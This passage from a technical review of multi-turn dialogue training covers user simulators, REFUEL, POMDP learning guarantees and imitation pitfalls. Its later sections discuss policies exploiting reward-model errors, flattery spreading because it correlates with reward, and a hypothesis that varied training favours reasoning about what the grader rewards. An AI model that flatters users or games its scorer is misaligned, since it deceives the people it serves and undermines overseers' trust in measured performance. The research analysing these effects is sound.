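| Interactive, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

On maths, interactive training beat static training by 4.3 points with the role-played simulator and by 6.5 with the calibrated one, but the 2.2-point difference between the simulators is within the variation between runs. On document editing, training with the role-played simulator left the model scoring well below the untrained model and producing much longer conversations. Training with the calibrated simulator avoided this, but the result was only 0.8 points above static training, which is also within the variation between runs.

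Comparing static training with the calibrated simulator best isolates policy-induced shift, because both use either Qwen3-235B's user turns or an imitation of them. The simulator has a clear benefit on one task, but we can't distinguish any benefit from chance on the other. The editing result with the role-played simulator is better evidence for the second theorem's general point, that the harm from a poor simulator can outweigh the benefit of interaction.

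The paper's explanation for the damage, that simulators accept flawed work, is less convincing because the reward in these experiments depends on the final document and not on the simulator's approval. The paper also reports that uncalibrated simulators reveal the target text too early. A policy could learn to wait for these leaks and then do badly with a user who doesn't supply them, although nobody tested this.

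Qwen3-235B, rather than a person, played the user in the recordings used for calibration. It also plays the user in the final test and judges the maths answers. Calibration therefore taught the training simulator to imitate the test user, although Wang and colleagues call the test independent of that simulator. The results show that a policy does better when its training simulator resembles the user it is tested with, but not that calibration makes a simulator resemble a person.

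Wang and colleagues could have used this design to test the theorems directly. Both users are language models, so the researchers could have estimated δ by comparing the probabilities that each user assigns to the same messages, and ε by doing the same for the two policies. They could then have compared the predicted limits with the measured gaps. They report neither estimate in the main text or the appendix, so the experiments don't test the size of the predicted loss, or whether it grows linearly or quadratically.

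It is also uncertain why the maths scores rose. According to the theory, interactive training should teach a model to recover from its mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 29 problems that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, and in these the trained model mostly avoided mistakes instead. They attribute 62% of the successes to solving the problem directly in fewer turns, 24% to reading a complicated expression correctly the first time, and 14% to doing the algebra before the arithmetic. In one example, the original model misread a nested square root and repeated the error for 14 turns despite corrections, while the trained model got it right in its first reply.

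*DRIFT* (2026) found the same thing in different experiments. Training on single replies did almost as well as multi-turn training on tests like MATH, mainly because the model's first answer improved. Outside maths, multi-turn training produced substantial gains, but single-turn training produced little because the model had not learned to use negative feedback. Maths problems are therefore a poor place to look for policy-induced shift. Multiple-choice questions are also flawed, because models trained with one method learned not to repeat answers and so could guess by elimination when they couldn't solve the problem.

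### REFUEL

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed comparison. Its method, REFUEL, trains on the policy's own conversations and needs no separate network to estimate the value of each reply. One step of REFUEL goes as follows.

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, which gives a transcript s.
2. From that transcript, the policy writes two alternative replies, y and y'.
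3. The policy and the simulator continue each version to the end of the conversation, and a reward model scores both, giving r and r'.
4. Training adjusts the new policy π to make the following quantity small, where πₜ is the current policy and η sets the size of the step:

( (1/η) [ ln(π(y|s)/πₜ(y|s)) − ln(π(y'|s)/πₜ(y'|s)) ] − (r − r') )²

The two conversations are the same up to the chosen turn, so on average the difference in their scores equals the difference in value between the two replies. Suppose the first conversation scores two points more than the second and η is 0.5. The loss is zero when the odds of y against y' have risen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A single pair is noisy because the simulated user may happen to be more cooperative in one conversation, but this noise averages out over many pairs.

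Using pairs also avoids a hard calculation. The ideal update multiplies each reply's probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the expected final score after that reply, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor for all possible replies, but it is the same for y and y', so it cancels in the difference.

Gao and colleagues note that going back to an earlier turn is trivial with text, since the program only has to feed the partial transcript to the model again. This works for the policy and for a simulator, but a person would remember the first conversation, so REFUEL in this form depends on simulated users.

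They trained Llama-3-8B on prompts from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the untrained model's in 500 test conversations. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's replies that GPT-4 preferred at each turn. The methods in the first four rows use the same kind of regression loss, but differ in whether training covers only the last reply or every turn, and in whether the transcripts are recordings or generated by the policy itself.

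| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, recorded transcripts | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last reply, own transcripts | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Every turn, recorded transcripts | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Every turn, own transcripts (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
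| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

In both pairs, the policy trained on recordings is better at the first turn and worse from the second turn on, as expected under policy-induced shift. At the first turn there is no earlier reply, so recordings and real use don't differ. By the fourth turn the policy is responding to a transcript it largely wrote, and training on its own transcripts adds about 6 points in each pair. With 500 conversations, any single figure could be off by about 4 points, so the consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any one figure.

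Wang and colleagues' first bound allows the loss at each turn to grow in proportion to the turn number. The advantage of training on the model's own transcripts grows steadily to 9.4 points at turn 5 when training covers only the last reply, but peaks at turn 4 when training covers every turn. Five noisy measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, but they are better evidence than a single final score that the problem builds up over a conversation.

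The larger Llama model is still better on average and falls behind REFUEL only at turns 4 and 5. The same simulator played the user in training and in the test, so the experiment contains no shift caused by the simulator.

Gao and colleagues also ran a version with users' questions taken from existing datasets, one of which contained questions written by people. The questions were fixed in advance, so they didn't react to the policy's replies. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's conversations to the untrained model's 82.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for training every turn on recorded transcripts. On UltraInteract, REFUEL reached 79.6% and training every turn on recorded transcripts reached 34.4%. Training only the last reply on recorded transcripts reached 70.4%, so the recordings can't be the whole explanation for the low score.

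### What coverage demands

REFUEL has a guarantee of a different form from Wang and colleagues' bounds. After N rounds of training, at least one of the policies it has produced satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O( H/√N + H√(Cₛ C_y e) )

Here π* is any policy we choose to compare with the trained policy, e is the average squared error of the regression in step 4, and O(·) hides constant factors. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one is one-sided, limiting how much worse the trained policy can be than π*.

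The coefficients Cₛ and C_y measure coverage. C_y is the largest ratio of a reply's probability under π* to its probability under the training policy. Cₛ is the largest such ratio for whole transcripts. If the training policy never does something that π* does, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Finite ratios can also be very large. Suppose π* is twice as likely as the training policy to give the best reply at every turn. A transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of everything in it. Users respond the same way to both policies, so their messages cancel out of the ratio, and each of the agent's replies leaves a factor of 2. After nine turns the ratio is 2⁹, or 512. At the tenth turn, Cₛ is at least 512 and C_y is at least 2, and the square root of their product is 32. With H = 10, the second term is 320√e. Leaving constants aside, the average squared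 error has to be under 0.00001 to keep this term below one point.

A factor of 2 is modest for a whole reply. If π* gives each word of a 100-word reply a probability only 10% higher than the training policy does, the ratio for the reply is almost 14,000. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so training can still succeed when the coefficient is large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error.

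Gao and colleagues' experiments are also far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The proof starts from a policy that picks replies at random and needs many rounds to make H/√N small. The UltraInteract experiment with simulated users started from a capable model and ran two rounds.

The same paper reports the KL divergence between each trained model and the original, a rare measurement of how far training moves a policy. We can use it to check Wang and colleagues' first bound. On Anthropic's dataset, the divergences range from 15.9 to 18.4. The bound uses a distance that can never exceed 2. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(2K) for a divergence of K, which is informative only if K is below 2. Even if we spread the smallest divergence evenly over five turns, the length of the longest conversations in the data, each turn has a divergence of 3.2. With these measurements, the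 bound therefore cannot rule out a loss of any size, although GPT-4 judged the trained models to be clear improvements.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Errors compound only if one mistake makes later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models for this effect, which it calls self-conditioning. The models looked up numbers and kept a running sum over many turns, a task designed to require no planning. They made more errors when the transcript already contained their own errors.

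Prompting the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably, because fewer old errors remained in the context. This works for a running sum, where only the latest total matters. In a conversation with a hidden goal, however, the user may have said what they wanted only in the early turns, and deleting those turns would discard the evidence that a belief state is supposed to preserve.

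*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises two further results of that work: larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering didn't show it. In the paper's own experiments, models that had failed to keep a running sum remained accurate when they only had to add 1 to a written counter at each step. How quickly errors compound therefore depends on the model and on the difficulty of each step, and a bound that assumes the worst after any mistake doesn't account for either. Conversation may be one of the harder cases. The paper cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

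### Retraining on logged conversations

*DRIFT* is an intermediate option between training on static recordings and training through continuous interaction. It generates conversations separately from the training updates and gives them different weights in fine-tuning. On most benchmarks, it matched or beat the reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with. This suggests that a policy can get much of the benefit of interactive training without new conversations at every update.

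*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for deployed services. The company releases a policy, logs its conversations for some days or weeks, retrains on the logs and releases the new policy. Each round first trains a model to predict the final return from a transcript and a candidate reply. GRPO then trains the policy on single replies, with the predicted return as the reward. Training uses no simulator.

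Their main theorem gives the direction of the change in return, which Wang and colleagues' bounds do not. Suppose that, after every transcript, the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected return as the old policy's, assuming the old policy handles the rest of the conversation. Then the new policy's return over whole conversations is at least as high as the old one's. This holds however much the two policies differ.

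The expected returns are hard to know. The logs contain only replies that the old policy gave, so the predicted returns may be wrong for the new replies that training is meant to discover. If the old policy nearly always gives the same reply, the predictions are reliable for that reply and few others. Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the agent's tone, length and use of emoji while collecting data. This improves coverage, but the logs then come from a different policy, so the return estimates must be corrected for the change.

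The experiments used six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The method had the highest return on new scenarios in five of the six. It raised the return over training each turn as a separate decision from 0.58 to 0.70 in a game about dividing books, hats and balls, but only from 0.54 to 0.55 in haggling over a second-hand sale. In a game about sharing camping supplies, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.54 for a method that learned only from whether the two sides had agreed.

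This procedure would avoid simulator-induced shift if it used real customers, because every logged conversation would be with a person. In the experiments, a language model with 7 billion parameters simulated the customers and did not change between rounds.

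## What general POMDP theory guarantees when conditions change

The error bounds for dialogue apply to an already trained policy. A more basic question is whether a system can find a good policy at all, even when conditions are the same in training and use.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe the hardest ones take exponentially long to solve. The result holds even if the designer knows every probability exactly. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that for POMDPs with no last step, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy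 earns more than a given return.

The second result doesn't apply to a dialogue system with a limit on turns. The first result is about the worst case, and many POMDPs are much easier to solve. We solved the two-city travel line by hand, and the designers of telephone systems found approximations good enough.

Learning the probabilities from experience adds a separate difficulty. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a worst case resembling a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state and stays there only if it takes the one right action at every step. The observations look the same in the good and bad states until the last step, when the agent gets a point if it is still in the good state. Suppose a sales agent chooses among three approaches at each of nine turns, and the merchant replies "I see" to all of them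 before finally accepting or refusing. If only one sequence works, the agent has 3⁹, or 19,683, sequences to try. In this worst case, the number of conversations needed grows exponentially with the number of turns.

### When replies reveal the state

Real merchants usually reveal something about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues formalize this as the weakly revealing condition. It uses a table of observation probabilities with one column for each hidden state, and requires the table's smallest singular value, α, to be above zero. This means that no two different mixtures of hidden states produce exactly the same observation probabilities. The larger α is, the easier it is to tell the mixtures apart.

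For the two-city travel line, α is 2p − 1, where p is the recogniser's accuracy. α is 0.6 on the good line, where the recogniser is right 80% of the time, and 0.2 on the noisy line, where it is right 60%. If the recogniser were right half the time, α would be zero and no number of calls would help.

Liu and colleagues prove their result for an algorithm called Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE), which works as follows.

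1. The program keeps a set of all the POMDPs that could plausibly have produced its data so far.
2. It finds the POMDP in the set that promises the highest return, along with the best policy for it.
3. It uses that policy for one conversation and records what happens.
4. It drops every POMDP that explains the enlarged data much worse than the best one does, and returns to step 2.

The optimism in step 2 makes the program explore. If the policy's return is as high as predicted, the policy is good; otherwise, the conversation provides evidence against that POMDP. The number of conversations OMLE needs to come within ε of the best possible return grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations, the horizon and 1/α, and in proportion to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues also prove that the number of conversations any algorithm needs must either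 depend on 1/α or be exponentially large.

A single reply in a dialogue rarely reveals everything. The tour guide to the Forbidden City has 40 states but only 25 observations, so its table can't meet the condition. Liu and colleagues extend the condition to the observations over the next m steps. The extended condition holds if, at each point, some sequence of actions would produce observations that distinguish the hidden states. In a conversation, those actions could be a series of well-chosen questions. But the number of conversations in the guarantee now grows with Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and a matching example shows that some POMDPs need on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ conversations, which is 324 for 18 actions and three steps.

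In 2021, Kwon and colleagues described latent MDPs, in which each episode takes place in one of several MDPs, chosen at random, and the agent isn't told which. This closely resembles talking to a user who has a fixed, unstated goal. Liu and colleagues report that learning is still exponentially hard in the worst case, but becomes feasible under extra assumptions, such as the agent finding out at the end of each episode which MDP it was in. A user simulator can always supply that information, because the program chose the goal. A telephone service would have to ask its callers afterwards, and some would give inaccurate answers to be polite.

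All these guarantees assume that the POMDP is the same in training and in use. If callers move to noisier phones, the system faces a different POMDP with a smaller α, and at best the theorem guarantees that it could learn again with more data.

Experimenters could in principle measure α for a telephone service by telling callers what to ask for, as they did for NJFun, and counting how often the recogniser returns each city. But open-ended chat has no finite table of hidden states and observations to fill in. The theorem also assumes that the system can compute its reward from what it observes, whereas the reward on the travel line depends on the city the caller wanted. Using a rating at the end of the call as the reward would meet this assumption, but the guarantee would then apply to ratings rather than to the original reward.

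The algorithm is also too slow to run at scale. A naive version of step 2 takes time exponential in H(S²A + SO), where S and O are the numbers of states and observations. For the tour guide, S²A + SO is 29,800 for each turn of the conversation. Liu and colleagues say that all existing algorithms for learning large classes of POMDPs have this weakness.

### Too few training environments

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, address distribution shift more directly. They show that an agent trained in a limited number of environments faces a POMDP when it has to act in new ones, even if it can fully observe them.

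Their example is a robot that feeds the otters at different zoos. It can find the otters by looking through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. At new zoos it will misread some of them, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, it would do better looking through the windows. A new map shows exactly where the otters are, but a robot that has seen few maps can't be sure how to read it.

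Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. The hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment M. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment, and its training data D rule some out and make others more likely. Each episode then takes place in an environment drawn from the updated probabilities. If the prior is right, meaning that the true environment really is a draw from it, the expected return of a policy π in use equals its return in this POMDP:

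J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

So the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best for unfamiliar environments, on average.

A second example shows how ordinary training misses that policy. Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong guess and had to keep guessing until it was right. By the end of training, its first guess on the training pictures was always right, so it had no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely.

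Suppose the agent should give a 90% chance to "shirt" and 10% to "coat". Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.1 points on average. If the answer is "coat", repeating "shirt" loses a point per guess until the episode ends. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the chances. It then says "shirt" 75% of the time and loses 0.6 points on average.

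Language models have the transcript as memory, but training has to reward using it. A chatbot trained with 200 simulated users, each with their own fixed opening message, could memorize what each user wants and never ask. That policy would be the best one for those 200 users but would work poorly for new users.

Ghosh and colleagues developed a method called LEEP to approximate the epistemic POMDP. It trains several policies, each on a different random sample of the training environments, and penalises each policy for departing from a combined one. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the policies favours. They tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels,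 PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, but LEEP avoided this decline.

An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the penalty accounts for part of the improvement. This is good evidence that the analysis identifies a real cause of failure, although the method is only a crude approximation to the theory. LEEP also has a guaranteed lower bound on the combined policy's return, but the bound is loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, no return can exceed 10, while the bound subtracts 141 times the average square root of the KL divergence between each policy and the combined one. The bound is therefore informative only if that average is below about 0.07.

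For a dialogue system that trains with a simulator and then talks to people, the usefulness of this guarantee depends on where the new users come from. The failure that Ghosh and colleagues mainly analyze occurs even when the new environments come from the same source as the training ones, because the training set is small. Developers can measure that damage by keeping some user profiles out of training. If the new users come from a different source, the guarantee depends on the prior including people who behave as they do. LEEP can't add such people because it only resamples the training users. If all of those users accept flawed work, for example, no sample will include a user who rejects it.

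In a trial by van Niekerk and colleagues, information about a tracker's uncertainty helped policies succeed with real people. This supports the general approach of having agents account for their own uncertainty, though the trial didn't test the equation.

Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that there is no principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments. They studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments, which shows how much of this work is still experimental.

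### Planning for several possible models

Suppose the designer of the travel line doesn't know whether the recogniser will be right 80% or 60% of the time. The table compares four policies under Williams's rewards.

| Policy | Return at 80% | Return at 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a ticket at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once, then issue | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| Ask twice, and a third time if the answers conflict | 5.6 | 0.5 | 3.04 |
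| Ask until one city is two hearings ahead | 5.9 | 0 | 2.94 |

If the two accuracies are equally likely, the third policy is the best available, even though it isn't the best at either accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for an epistemic POMDP may likewise take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment, and that a policy that is optimal for one of those environments can do arbitrarily badly on average. Here the third policy has only a tiny advantage, which it gains by treating a conflict between the first two answers as a sign of a bad line, on which further questions are less useful.

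In a robust POMDP, the designer specifies a set of possible models and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. Osogami (2015), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, proved that this worst-case return is a convex function of the belief state. Standard POMDP algorithms rely on the same property, so modified versions can calculate the robust policy. If the true model is in the set, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least the worst-case return.

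On the travel line, the robust policy is to ask once, which earns at least 1 point. If the line is good, this policy earns 0.9 points a call less than the best policy for a good line. The result depends heavily on the set of accuracies the designer allows for. Below 55% accuracy, asking even one question loses more points than it gains. A cautious designer who allows for 50% accuracy would therefore get a robust policy that asks nothing and issues tickets at random, whatever the line is like.

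So the useful range is narrow, and choosing it takes data. Data exist for a recogniser because companies can measure how error rates vary between callers. For users' behaviour, the designer would need limits on how much real users' responses might differ from simulated ones after every possible transcript. Nobody can list all those transcripts, although a sample of real conversations would give an average difference.

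Bayesian methods keep a probability for each possible model and revise it as evidence comes in. The system on the travel line could learn the recogniser's accuracy this way without anyone telling it which tickets were right. If it asks twice in every call, the two answers agree 68% of the time on the good line and 52% of the time on the bad one. After 100 calls, the observed share would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true share, which in most cases is enough to favour one accuracy strongly. The robust policy asks only once per call, so it could never learn the accuracy this way.

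This inference works only if the errors are independent. If an accent makes the recogniser mishear some callers in the same way each time, the answers agree more often and the system overestimates the quality of the line.

Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, applied the Bayesian approach to users' behaviour. The system learned by talking to a simulated user who wanted a small humanoid robot, a Nao, to walk around and fetch objects. The model had 2,112 states, 37 robot actions and 16 kinds of things a user could say. The system kept a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities in its transition model instead of fixing them beforehand. This distribution works like a running count. Suppose the system starts with one imaginary user who says "no" to a wrong confirmation and one who says something else. If the user says "no" in 8 of the first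 10 real cases, the system estimates the probability of a "no" at 9/12, or 75%.

The program planned two steps ahead, averaging over both the hidden state and the uncertain probabilities. Lison compared two versions of the model. One had a separate set of probabilities for each situation, with 228 parameters. The other used six general rules with 14 parameters. One such rule might be that a user will usually object if the robot asks them to confirm something they didn't want. Returns rose with experience for both versions, but the version with rules learned much faster, and most of its parameters settled after a few conversations.

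Lison also measured the KL divergence between the program's predictions of the user's next action and the actual probabilities. This is similar to the quantity δ in Wang and colleagues' simulator bound. Lison could calculate it because the user was a simulator, built from eight recorded interactions, about 50 minutes in total, between people and a robot controlled by a human operator. Lison never tried the learned policies with people, and named that as the most important next step.

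The method would also have trouble with change, because a running count gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose recognition accuracy drops to 60% after 1,000 utterances at 80%. Another 100 utterances would lower the estimate only to about 78%. The designer can discount old data, but has to decide how quickly. If users do something that the six rules can't express, no amount of data will correct the model.

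### Copying someone who knew more

Imitation can fail even without compounding errors, because the demonstrator may have known something that the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a text, then wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about what the demonstrator knew.

Suppose the travel line's recordings come from human operators who could see each caller's past bookings. They began each call by naming a city, and 90% of the time it was the one the caller wanted. A model learns to imitate them from the recorded words alone. On a new call, it has no information about which city the caller wants, so it says "Boston" half the time. In the recordings, 90% of the callers who heard "Boston" from an operator wanted Boston, so the model predicts the rest of the conversation as if someone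 who had seen the caller's past bookings had chosen the city.

The recogniser then returns "Austin", with its usual accuracy of 80%. The model implicitly gives Boston a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Austin a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so its probability for Boston is still 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. The correct probability is 0.20, because the model's own words were not evidence about the caller. More recordings would only make the model's estimate of the misleading 90% more precise.

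Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. The model should treat its own actions as interventions, which change the world but give no evidence about the world's hidden causes. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn this if a teacher corrects its actions during training. The belief update in a POMDP avoids the error automatically because it uses the agent's action only to predict what happens next.

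Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied cases in which the hidden information gradually becomes clear during an episode. They proved that learners that practise on their own episodes handle such cases better than learners trained only on recordings, because they learn to recover from their early guesses. Learners trained only on recordings often kept repeating an early action. In simulated control tasks, they did worse when they could see the history than when they couldn't, while learners that practised used the history to identify the hidden context.

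This failure can happen whether or not users change, because it comes from a difference in information between the demonstrator and the learner. A company running a dialogue service can often check for this difference easily, since it knows what was on its operators' screens. It can hide the extra information from the operators while they make the recordings, or give it to the system as well. Neither is possible with a language model's general training text, because nobody knows what each writer knew. Foster and colleagues' more favourable bound for imitation doesn't apply when the learner lacks information the demonstrator had, because it requires the learner to be able to reproduce the expert exactly.

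### Curves fitted to measurements

Research on reward models instead started from measurements and looked for a formula that fit them. A policy trained against a learned reward model eventually exploits that model's errors, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured when this happens. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on the gold model's judgements, and trained policies against these other models.

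Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on such things as the size of the reward model. (This α has no connection with the one for revealing observations.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it, further training makes the answers worse. The whole improvement is gone once d is e, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak.

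The input to this curve, d, is easy to measure, and it was between 4.0 and 4.3 for the models that Gao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's conversations. If α/β were 3, the curve would peak at 7.4 and the models would still have room to improve. If α/β were 2, it would peak at 2.7 and they would have been trained too long. Finding out which is the case would require fitting α and β on conversations of this kind, which takes gold scores at several stages of training.

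A penalty for moving away from the original policy is a common way to limit overoptimisation. Unexpectedly, the penalty in these experiments raised the learned reward model's score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Also unexpectedly, larger policies gained less from training but overoptimised about as much as smaller ones.

The curve also fits at least one other setting. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them with half the error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's choices as the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on new feedback. This slowed the decline,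 but each round helped less than the last.

The formula's predictions have limits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it, which a developer would want when deciding how many more comparisons to collect. The formula also has no term for a change of users. The gold scores came from models, so the formula doesn't qualify as an empirically checked theory in the sense used here, which requires results from real users. It is still much closer to one than the theorems are, because it gives a definite number that an experiment can contradict.

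### Which habits does training spread?

A newer line of work tries to predict how a model's behaviour changes during reinforcement learning. It borrows from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it goes together with reproductive success. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)

where z measures the trait in each reply and w is the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user. If an update multiplies the probability of each flattering reply by 1.2 and of each other reply by 0.95, the covariance is 0.04 and the share of flattery rises to 24%. The reward need not mention flattery. It's enough that flattering replies tend to score well for some other reason.

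*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tried this with a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the experiment varied how strongly an unrelated trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation reproduced how its frequency changed over time. In another form of the coverage problem, a trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however useful it would have been.

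In a language model, raising the probability of one reply also changes the probabilities of others, so the simple equation might have failed. But in tests on small language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates followed the measured changes closely.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. It separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers, who also come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified the decomposition across several training pipelines and models. The part they tested is whether the measured pressures add up to the observed change.

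The framework also predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, training on more varied environments should favour strategies that work in all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model in which enough variety in training makes reasoning about the reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

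If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the advice drawn from the epistemic POMDP, which is to train a dialogue agent with many different simulated users. That variety should make the agent less likely to memorise the users and more likely to ask what they want. But if one model scores all the conversations, the agent may learn to give responses that model scores highly, because this works with every user.

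These equations describe how a trait changes during training, with the users and scorer used there. If asking questions raises the score with simulated users, the covariance is positive and the habit becomes more common. Real users may find the same questions tedious, but a developer could detect that from the covariance only by measuring it again in conversations with them.

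## Simulated users and transfer to people

Few developers can get enough conversations with people to train a policy. NJFun learned from 311 calls, but its state had only 62 possible values. Later POMDP systems needed about 100,000 conversations even in a simplified belief space, and Young and colleagues write that too few real users are willing to help train a system. Language models need about as many. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300 training steps of 320 conversations each for a single run, or about 96,000 in total.

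Recorded dialogues can't supply all the data a policy needs, because they show only how users replied to the system that was recorded. A simulator can reply to anything the policy tries. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) called the lack of data "a major roadblock" and noted that few of the proposed simulators had been tested quantitatively on real data.

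Training with a simulator brings the risk of simulator-induced shift, because the policy learns what works for users who respond as the simulator does.

### Building a simulated user

The simplest early simulators counted how often real callers gave each response to each system action, and drew responses at those rates. The simulated caller had no goal, so it might ask for Boston and two turns later for London. Later versions gave the simulated caller a goal and some memory.

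Agenda-based simulators use rules to keep the simulated caller consistent. The simulator draws a goal, such as a morning flight to Boston, and turns it into a list of things the caller still has to say. Each system action changes the list. If the system asks about Austin, for example, a correction goes to the top. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gasic and colleagues made some of the caller's decisions random and estimated their probabilities from data on real users. A designer still has to write the rules for each kind of service.

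A role-played simulator is a general language model with a prompt describing who it is and what it wants, so it needs no rules or recordings. Using a prompt from earlier work, Suh and colleagues instruct the model to make little effort, leave out details at first and make occasional mistakes. The model writes down its thoughts before each message. This approach works for almost any topic, but developers trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant, and some effects of that training persist when it plays a user.

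Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built a fine-tuned simulator, UserLM-8B, in three steps.

1. They took 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.
2. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, in general terms.
3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict each of the user's messages from the summary and the transcript so far. The model also learned to output a marker when the user stopped.

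The simulator needs a summary to direct it to a task, but the summary has to be vague. If the summary is complete, the simulator just copies out the details.

In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B. The role-played simulators also rarely ended a conversation. They scored at most 16 out of 100 for stopping when the real user stopped, while UserLM-8B scored 64.

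Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant on maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't test the assistant with human users on these tasks. UserLM-8B passed on about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands, such as a name for the function. Real users also omit details and add demands, but a simulator that does so too often makes the assistant look worse than it is.

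### Policies that exploit the simulator

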